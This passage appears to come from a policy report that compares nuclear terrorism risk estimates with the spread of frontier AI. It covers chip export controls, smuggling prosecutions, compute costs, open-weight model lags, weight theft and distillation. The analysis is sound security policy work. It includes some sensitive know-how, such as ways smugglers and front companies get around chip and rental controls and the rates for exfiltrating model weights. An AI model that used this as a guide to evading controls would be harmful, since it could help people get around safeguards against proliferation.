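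Even so, it counts against the common reassurance that only a few scientists with secret knowledge could design a bomb. If three beginners could design one with 1960s libraries, keeping designs secret is not what has stopped terrorists. That also makes al-Qaeda's failure more surprising. The group had years in Afghanistan but, on Albright's reading, produced designs that would not have worked, which suggests that it never recruited even a few good physicists.

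### One in a million, or 29 percent

Mueller and Bunn have both tried to put numbers on the risk, and the results are very far apart.

Mueller lists 20 barriers that a group would have to cross, from finding a corrupt insider to setting off the bomb. If the group had an even chance at each, as he first supposes, its chance of crossing all 20 would be one half multiplied by itself 20 times, or about one in a million. If its chance at each were one in three, which he thinks more realistic, its overall chance would be about one in 3.5 billion.

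Bunn supposes that two capable groups exist and that each has a 30 percent chance of making a serious attempt in any year, which gives six attempts a decade. He then divides these attempts among four ways of getting a weapon or material.

| Way of getting it | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
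| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gift from a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All four | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

An attempt therefore has a 20 percent chance of obtaining what the group needs. Bunn gives the group a 40 percent chance of then turning this into a working bomb, and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating that bomb. Multiplying the three gives a 5.6 percent chance of success per attempt. Over six attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^6, or about 29 percent per decade.

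Bunn calls the inputs one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own. Halving both the chance of getting material and the chance of building the bomb lowers the result to 8 percent. He counted three to six known attempts in the previous fifteen years, which would mean that each group had a 10 to 20 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year. He used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. At 15 percent, the model gives about 16 percent per decade.

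Repeated attempts explain little of the gap between Bunn's and Mueller's estimates. They raise Bunn's figure about fivefold, from 5.6 percent to 29 percent. But a single attempt in his model is already nearly 60,000 times likelier to succeed than one in the more generous version of Mueller's, and a hundred attempts at Mueller's odds would raise the total chance of success only to one in 10,000.

Most of the gap between Bunn's and Mueller's estimates comes from the number of steps and the chance of success at each. Bunn has three steps, while Mueller has 20 with a 50 percent chance at each, and a long enough list at those odds will make any project look impossible. To match Bunn's 5.6 percent over 20 barriers, a group would need about an 87 percent chance at each one. The disagreement is mainly about whether a typical barrier on Mueller's list stops half of all capable groups or about one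 in eight.

The answer depends partly on whether a group can try again. Suppose it has an even chance of getting past a barrier on each attempt and can make up to three attempts. Its chance of getting past each barrier rises to 87.5 percent, and its chance of getting past all 20 rises to about 7 percent, slightly more than Bunn's figure. Al-Qaeda kept looking after several swindles. But a buyer who walks into a police trap doesn't get a second try, and neither does a group whose insider confesses.

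Mueller also multiplies the probabilities as if the barriers were independent, but a group that has crossed the first ten is probably unusually capable and so more likely to cross the rest. Suppose nine groups each have a 50 percent chance at each of 20 barriers, and a tenth group has a 90 percent chance. The average chance per barrier is 54 percent, which would give about a one in 220,000 chance of crossing all 20. But the tenth group has a 12 percent chance of crossing them all, so a group picked at random from the ten has about a 1.2 percent chance, some 2,700 times higher. A few exceptional groups can therefore account for nearly all of the risk.

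Dependence between barriers can also work against the plotters. Mueller stresses that a successful theft may set off a search that makes every later barrier harder to pass. Bunn's single figure of 40 percent for building the bomb covers everything he and Mueller disagree about at this stage. If the sceptics are right and the figure should be 4 percent, his model gives about 3 percent per decade, which is much lower but still far above one in a million.

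Neither man measured his inputs. Bunn notes that expert estimates for the following decade ran from 1 to 50 percent. He adds that a 2005 poll of specialists by Senator Richard Lugar averaged 29 percent, which happened to match Bunn's own result.

### What zero successes prove

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was "more likely than not" on the current path. No such attack occurred. In a 2018 article for NDU Press, Allison stressed that he had also said governments could reduce the risk to nearly zero if they acted. Governments did remove and guard a good deal of nuclear material, so the absence of an attack is consistent with both a wrong forecast and a warning that worked.

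The years without an attack are strong evidence against the highest estimates. In 2007 the blog Arms Control Wonk criticised a figure of 20 percent a year. If that figure had been right and constant, the chance of reaching late 2026 without an attack would have been between 1 and 2 percent. Under Bunn's model, which puts the risk at 29 percent per decade, the chance of two decades without an attack is about half. A reader who thought in 2006 that Bunn's inputs and Mueller's were equally likely to be right should now favour Mueller's by about two to one, a modest shift for twenty years of evidence.

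The comparison with states has the same weakness. Ten states have built nuclear weapons. Mueller's Cato chapter lists Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan as countries that backed away from programs. Adding Iraq, Iran and Syria makes eight that tried without finishing, so the success rate is 10 in 18, or a little over half. This rate is rough because several of the eight stopped for political reasons, and counting every country that did early research would make the list longer. With 30 programs, the rate would be one in three.

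If non-state groups had the same 50 percent chance of success as states, three serious attempts would all fail one time in eight. If their chance were one in three, all three would fail about 30 percent of the time. Three failures are therefore not unlikely enough in either case to show that being a state makes a difference.

The failures also put an upper limit on the true success rate. At the 95 percent limit, an unbroken run of failures would still happen one time in 20. For three failures, (1 − p)^3 = 0.05, so the upper limit is p = 63 percent.

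| Serious attempts, all failed | Chance of this if each had even odds | 95 percent upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 percent | 78 percent |
| 3 | 12.5 percent | 63 percent |
| 6 | 1.6 percent | 39 percent |
| 10 | 0.1 percent | 26 percent |

Which row applies is a matter of judgment. Bunn and Roth's count of two groups matches the first. Adding either the Chechen militants, who Bunn thought might qualify, or the Islamic State, because of its surveillance in Belgium, gives three. Bunn's upper figure of six counts attempts rather than groups, and the attempts were not independent, because the same inexperienced buyers made several of them. Ruling out Bunn's 5.6 percent chance of success per attempt in this way would take about 52 failures in a row, or nearly 90 years at the pace he assumed.

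Few groups may have tried to build a bomb because the task looks so hard. Mueller argues that groups explore the idea briefly, see what it would take and go back to ordinary explosives. A memo on an al-Qaeda laptop seized in 2004 advised members to "make use of that which is available". Allison's list of possible nuclear terrorists included the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, but Hezbollah had seats in parliament and a great deal to lose, and Moore found no good reason to think it wanted a bomb. The lack of an attempt doesn't show whether a group expected to fail or never wanted a weapon.

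The stage at which the attempts failed is more informative than their number. Aum and al-Qaeda both failed to get the nuclear material for a bomb, as did Iraq and Libya, which had far more help. The conclusion that no group will produce its own material is well supported by the industrial demands of production and the experience of governments, but not by the two terrorist groups, which hardly began. The conclusion that no group will steal or buy enough is less well supported, because it rests on better guards, frequent police stings and the poor judgment of a handful of buyers. No group has got far enough to show whether it could finish a bomb once it had the material, so the answer to that question depends entirely on which experts one believes.

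## AI chips and training: who the hardware controls stop

None of Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda, Iraq or Libya ever had enough fissile material for a bomb. The nearest equivalent barrier in AI is the supply of specialised chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the best of these chips to China, and it has changed the rules repeatedly.

### From design to data centre

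Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most AI chips but owns no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the advanced ones with lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which three companies make, and a factory must package the memory with the processor. Memory and packaging were in short supply in late 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

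Data-centre operators then put the chips into servers, usually eight to a server, and connect thousands of servers. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models, and they rent much of that capacity to other companies.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the AI chip supply chain with nuclear supply. Each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chain have only one to three. Fewer governments would therefore have to agree to block sales. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could cut off nearly all advanced chips, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group has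 48 members.

Having few sellers is less of an obstacle when buyers can use older equipment. Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium on centrifuges that Europe's enrichment industry had already replaced, because a bomb needs a fixed amount of material at a fixed purity. A company that wants a frontier model has to keep up with rivals who get better chips every year or two. The concentration of the chip industry is therefore a serious obstacle to reaching the frontier, but a much weaker one to training a model of some fixed ability.

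Secret production is also harder for chips than for enriched uranium. Kemp thought a few dozen people could build a bomb-scale enrichment plant in a space the size of a school cafeteria. Sastry and colleagues think it would be very difficult for anyone to build a factory that made untraced chips anywhere near the state of the art.

### The work in one training run

Engineers measure training in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Belfield put the largest runs in 2024 at about 10^26 operations. The calculation resembles the one for centrifuges, which divides the separative work in a bomb's worth of uranium by what each machine can do:

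chip-hours = operations ÷ (operations per second × share of capacity used × 3,600)

Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, does about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from other chips. If developers get 40 percent of that speed, the 10^26-operation run takes 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600), or about 70 million chip-hours. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips.

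At $2 per chip-hour, a common rental price in late 2024, the run costs about $140 million. Buying the chips at $30,000 each would cost about $870 million, not including servers, cables and a building. Neither figure includes salaries, failed runs or earlier experiments, just as Kemp's 24 months for developing a centrifuge did not include building the plant.

The table applies the same assumptions to smaller and larger runs. The operation counts come from Belfield, except the one for 2026. Companies rarely publish the size of their runs, so the 2026 row assumes that training compute kept doubling every six months, the trend Ansari (2026) reports for frontier systems in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

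| Run | Operations | H100s needed for 100 days | Rental cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 × 10^21 | Less than 1 | $2,800 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 5,800 | $28 million |
| Largest in 2024 | 10^26 | 29,000 | $140 million |
| Largest in 2026, if the trend held | 1.6 × 10^27 | 460,000 | $2.2 billion |
| Possible by 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | 58 million | $280 billion |

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips each do roughly two and a half times as much work as an H100, so the 2024 run would need only about 11,600 of them. The 2026 run would need about 185,000, which would cost $7.4 billion at $40,000 a chip. Frontier training has become more expensive even though each operation has become cheaper. Yet anyone with a few thousand dollars can now repeat the computation behind GPT-2, a leading model in 2019.

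### Who could do it unnoticed

With cooling and other equipment, 29,000 H100s draw about 40 megawatts, ten times what Union Carbide's analysts expected a small secret centrifuge plant to need. They also release more heat than North Korea's plutonium reactor.

Infrared images can reveal a data centre's heat but not what its computers are doing. Sastry and colleagues note that most large data centres hold ordinary servers, and that a determined government could hide one underground at greater cost. Ansari adds that power use alone is not enough to tell AI training from climate modelling, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms. Thousands of ordinary data centres resemble one used for AI training, whereas few harmless buildings resembled the reactors that Israel bombed in Iraq and Syria. A government could therefore probably conceal the purpose of a training run on its own territory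 even if everyone could see the building.

Anyone who rents chips has to go through the company that owns them, and these providers already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing. Software can identify AI training from such data with 95 percent accuracy, according to Ansari, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a project among several providers.

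A cloud customer renting 29,000 chips would stand out at almost any provider, but one renting 5,800, enough to match GPT-4's training, could pass for a well-funded start-up. A 2023 presidential order directed American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Smuggled servers

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang said Nvidia itself had complied with the controls. Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

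The alleged methods of smuggling AI hardware resemble those of nuclear smugglers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five American prosecutions with 14 defendants. In one, the supposed buyer was a property company that had never completed a deal. In another, workers at an American warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that did not exist. In a third, the paperwork listed the destination as Malaysia or Singapore, where exports did not then need a licence. Pakistan's agents similarly bought inverters for a supposed textile mill, and Khan's suppliers sent parts through Malaysia and Dubai.

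The largest case concerns the American server maker Super Micro Computer. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder, over servers worth at least $2.5 billion. Super Micro's compliance team had counted 2,107 servers at a buyer in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real machines were already in China. They also say a December 2025 recording shows men using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. One defendant has pleaded guilty, the co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third is at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

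If each of the 2,107 missing servers held eight H100-class chips, together they held about 17,000, enough to finish a 10^26-operation training run in under six months. The full $2.5 billion would have bought three or four times as many servers, but EconoTimes reports only that some of the equipment reached China.

Other cases are smaller. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. One was a senior manager at Nvidia, the first of its employees known to face such a charge, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China. Those servers would hold about 590 chips, which would take more than five years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the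 arrest of the owner of a California technology company over another $300 million of equipment.

Smuggled servers, unlike smuggled centrifuge parts, are useful even if only some of the order arrives. Libya's centrifuge parts were useless without the missing rotors, but every server that arrives works, and a buyer with half its order can train at half the speed. But 25 kilograms of stolen HEU could cause a catastrophe, while a few hundred stolen chips barely matter for frontier training. Chip controls can therefore work even if a good many chips get through. Nobody knows how many do, because the court cases cover only smugglers who were caught.

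### Rented chips abroad

A company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country and download the finished model. For years American rules controlled where chips went but did not stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that many used chips in Southeast Asia this way. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had also leased or sold chips to companies there.

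The US Commerce Department rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

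Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 doing 16-bit operations scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At 40 percent use, 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, about as long as Iran's first 500 centrifuges would have needed to produce one significant quantity.

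A developer could try to stay below the limit by renting 750 chips in each of many places. But training one large model that way requires linking the sites, and the rule counts linked data centres as one. Smaller experiments don't need linked sites. Enforcement also depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers, and Pakistan's European suppliers often knew nothing about the buyers behind their customers.

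The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

Power companies use a legal version of this route when they pay foreign plants to enrich their uranium. The plant's operators know exactly what they are making, and inspectors can follow the product because it leaves in a weighed and sealed cylinder. The owner of a data centre may not know what a customer has trained, and the trained model leaves as a file, which is harder to track than a cylinder.

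### Licensed sales and the bills in Congress

China can also buy some chips legally. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News.

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the worked example applies to it. A Chinese company with licences for 29,000 of them could lawfully repeat the largest training run of 2024. The United States has put other interests ahead of its controls before, as with Pakistan during the Afghan war. With chips, the government also takes a share of the sales, so it has a small financial reason to allow more.

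Congress may tighten the rules again. Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act added to the Senate's annual defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their versions of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures to the final text (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

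The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Scott's approval was the last that the measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). They had not become law by 5 December, but they probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Negotiators were also considering the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism on exported chips that can reveal illegal diversion, such as a location check or periodic audits. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a buyer could move equipment before the inspectors arrive. The Super Micro case supports this objection, since the sticker-swapping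 happened the night before an inspection. Iraq's crash program in 1990 also relied on finishing between two IAEA visits.

### Chinese chips, old stocks and cheaper training

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each did only half the work of an H100, they would be enough for three runs of 10^26 operations at once. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so its factories make these chips by slower and more wasteful methods. Pakistan and North Korea also replaced imports with their own machines, but once their centrifuges worked they did not need to match Europe's best, whereas Chinese chips have to compete with Nvidia's next generation.

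Some Chinese designers have used TSMC's factories through intermediaries. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the design firm Sophgo after one of its chips turned up in a Huawei processor. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for factories outside China to accept such orders.

Companies could also buy chips before the controls began. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded the AI company DeepSeek, had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips when the 2022 rules came in. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so a 10^26 run on that stock would take around two and a half years. A stockpile of chips becomes much less useful within a few years, while highly enriched uranium from the 1960s is as useful in a bomb today as it was then.

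Developers can also make do with less compute. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had adapted to earlier American limits. That is 4 percent of the chip-hours in the worked example. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million, though DeepSeek noted that this excludes earlier research and experiments. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, but they don't necessarily close the gap with the leaders, who can use the same methods on far more chips.

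### The dispute over chips and uranium

Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that four properties make compute a good target for controls. Governments can detect it because large clusters need a lot of power, and they can deny people access to it because chips are physical objects. They can also measure it, and very few companies supply it. Data, algorithms and trained models lack most of these properties because anyone can copy them.

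Sastry and colleagues also list limits to hardware controls. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the compute needed for any given ability, and some specialised models could be dangerous without needing much compute. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips, evade the rules or build their own supply chain. To protect privacy and ordinary users, they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, so their controls would not affect a group training a small model.

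In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should keep AI chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, as they once tried to do with uranium. Governments would track shipments and inventories, and could use features built into the chips to confirm where they are. Hendrycks and his coauthors do not expect these controls to hold back the great powers, which would instead deter one another by threatening to sabotage their rivals' most dangerous AI projects.

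AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that governments cannot withhold any AI input the way they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Smugglers already get chips past the controls, Chinese companies may in time match TSMC and ASML, and better algorithms can replace some hardware. AI also becomes more useful by degrees, whereas any nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. On this view, export controls only delay the spread of AI capabilities, and AI needs something closer to the bodies that set standards for aviation or medicines.

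The essay understates how replaceable nuclear suppliers are. Plutonium and enriched uranium are industrial products made from an ore that many countries have, not scarce minerals as the essay describes them. By Peter Jenkins's count, thirteen states built enrichment facilities without outside help. No country can yet make a frontier AI chip alone, so by that measure chips are currently easier to withhold than the means of making a bomb.

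Its argument about time is stronger. Ansari warns that the time left in which a few companies dominate chipmaking is shrinking, while the most useful safeguards do not exist yet. A meter built into each chip to count its operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough of the world's data centres. If companies started now, it would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. By then a good share of the world's chips may come from Chinese manufacturers with no reason to install it.

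AI chips are also more like centrifuges than uranium, because they are the machines that make the product, a trained model. Nuclear controls cover both the machines and the material they make, so a state that gets around the controls on machines still faces inspectors. A rule that covers only chips does not restrict a model once someone has trained it.

### Which actors cannot train a frontier model

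Export controls place almost no limit on large American companies. Lack of money stops their smaller competitors. Belfield expects the largest training runs possible by 2030 to be out of reach for any start-up, university or open-source group, and for almost any company.

The controls delay China's developers at the frontier, probably by months to a few years, but do not stop them. Chinese companies have access to licensed H200s, smuggled Blackwells, Huawei's chips and, until the new rule takes full effect, rented data centres abroad. Together these can support training runs as large as the biggest of 2024. A run on the scale estimated for 2026 needs about 185,000 Blackwell chips, ten times the number that may have been in the 2,107 missing servers. The delay will shrink if Chinese factories improve faster than TSMC and Nvidia do.

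The chip controls restrict small states under American embargo much more tightly. Iran and North Korea have no advanced chip factories and cannot legally import Nvidia's best products. Both have long experience of illicit purchasing, so either might smuggle in enough chips over several years to repeat a training run from 2023 or 2024. Reaching the frontier would cost billions of dollars a year and require suppliers they do not have. Their position could change quickly if China had chips to spare and chose to share them, as it reportedly shared weapons-grade uranium with Pakistan.

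Terrorist groups can't train a frontier model either, but export controls have little to do with it. A group would rent 29,000 chips rather than import them, and it could do so through a front company in Europe, because the November rule applies only to customers from embargoed countries. The main obstacles are the cost of renting the chips, the provider's suspicion and the shortage of engineers willing to help. These are smaller than the obstacles to enriching uranium, because training a model is legal, leaves no contamination and can be finished in months.

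The price of a training run of any fixed size is also a temporary barrier. Aum Shinrikyo reportedly spent $30 million on making sarin, slightly more than the $28 million rental cost of GPT-4's training. If computing costs halve every two years, the $140 million run of 2024 will cost $30 million by early 2029. If better methods also halve the operations needed each year, the cost of matching that run's model would already have fallen to $30 million by mid-2026. The frontier has moved far ahead since 2024, but a group planning an attack needs only a model good enough for the attack, and it may not have to train one.

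## Finished AI models: who can copy, run or steal them

A group that cannot train a model can use one someone else has trained. A trained model is also far easier to move than HEU. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes and would fit on one portable hard drive.

A model can reach a non-state user in four ways. Its developer can publish the weights or sell access to the model, a thief can copy the weights, and a rival can train a new model on the original's answers.

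### Published weights

Several companies publish their models' weights. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* offers all 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file) for download, with instructions for running the model. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026.

There are good reasons to release a model's weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, notes that users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their work and rely on it not to change. But according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user, fix a weakness in every copy or withdraw the model. Nobody can reverse a release, whereas Russia could dilute 500 tonnes of its highly enriched uranium.

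### Measuring the delay

Open-weight models are usually weaker than the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. The gap is easiest to express as a time lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that combines many benchmark scores. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well.

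The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November with a score of 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day each day until a stronger open-weight model comes out. None had by 3 December, so the lag was 93 days. The best closed model scored 368 by then. Raschka puts several other major open-weight models between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1) and 175 days (Ergo) behind at release.

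The research group Epoch AI averaged the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, so its figure includes the waits between releases. Because every score has a margin of error, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5 percent of the samples, which gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag was six months.

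The choice of tests matters even more. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark but not to a private one, whose questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking, the ability that most worries security agencies. AISI tested two earlier models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In AISI's simulated break-ins to whole computer networks, which require planning a long series of steps, GLM-5.2 only matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it comes from few networks.

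The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, and about as capable at hacking as one from February 2026.

| Measured by | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, publicly available closed models | About 2 months at Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, 3 by 3 December |
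| Epoch AI | General, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Two other estimates, both based on the length of tasks a model can finish, fall in the same range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives 5.7 months for hacking.

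So the three-month figure is best read as the lag on familiar tests shortly after a strong release. Six months or more is a safer guess for difficult work that benchmarks don't cover. Both lags are much shorter than the twenty years Pakistan lost on the plutonium route. AISI also found that the gap in hacking, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, has been narrowing. It cautions, however, that open-weight models may not soon repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

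These figures leave out models that laboratories have not released. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable systems, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. Outsiders learn of such a gap only if the company tells them, so adding it to the published lag is guesswork.

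### Stealing the weights

In the best-known losses of model weights, as with fissile material, the weak point was people with authorized access. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model.

Copying Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about three and a half hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the copy would take two weeks, giving its security staff that long to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. They are the closest thing in AI to the detector at a plutonium plant's door, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

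Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, described 38 ways an attacker could gain access to model weights and five levels of defence. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They doubted that a company could reach the highest level without government help. Anthropic's 2025 security standard aimed to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups and most insiders, but did not claim to stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

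A state also gains more from a theft, because it can use stolen weights as a starting point for its own training and run them for millions of users. A terrorist group would have little reason to risk stealing a closed model that the public can already use, since, going by the lags above, it could probably download a comparable model legally within a year. It would have more reason to steal a model that the laboratory had never released. HEU does not become legally available in this way, so a group that wants a bomb has no such alternative to theft.

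### Training on another model's answers

A company can also copy much of a model's ability without having its weights. It sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

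A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models distilled this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had recently stopped being consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The wider lag on private tests supports the memorandum's point about benchmarks, but a distilled model that is weaker on average can still be strong at one dangerous task.

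Distillation can be very cheap for someone who starts from a published model. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) improved an open-weight model's reasoning with 1,000 examples taken from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about $14 of computing at the $2 per chip-hour used for the training runs above. The base model still limited the result, and reaching the frontier this way takes a strong one, which is why the accused companies were already training large models of their own. A small group gains more from waiting for those companies to publish their models.

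### What it costs to run one

To run a model, a computer has to hold all of its weights in fast memory. At half a byte each, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, but a minority are stored more precisely, which brings the total to 1.56. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight of them has 2,304 gigabytes and can hold the model. A server with eight of the slightly older B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes, about 25 too few.

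Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) lists the eight-chip server at $53.92 an hour on 12 November 2026. Spheron rents out such servers, so it has an interest in making this look easy. In its test of K3.1 Pro, the single server produced 2,073 tokens (words or parts of words) a second while handling 64 requests at once, which works out to about $7.20 per million tokens at the November price. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million for K3's output on its own service. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for the earlier K3, which is the same size, but that advice is for a company serving many customers.

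Training cost far more. Moonshot AI has not published a figure for K3, but Epoch AI estimates that an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Each token passes through 104 billion of K3's parameters, compared with 32 billion for the previous generation. If Moonshot AI trained K3 on the same amount of text, the run took roughly 3.25 times as many operations, or 1.9 × 10^25:

1.9 × 10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 13 million chip-hours, or about $26 million at $2 an hour

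This is close to the estimate for GPT-4 and would cover 55 years' rent on the eight-chip server. A group that downloads the weights doesn't have to pay for training.

Smaller models cost less still. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's hacking-capable model has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, these would fill half the memory of eight H100s, which rent for under $18 an hour at Spheron's prices. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip match frontier models within a year. Someone running one of those at home doesn't need a cloud provider, which might question how they use it.

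### Thousands of agents

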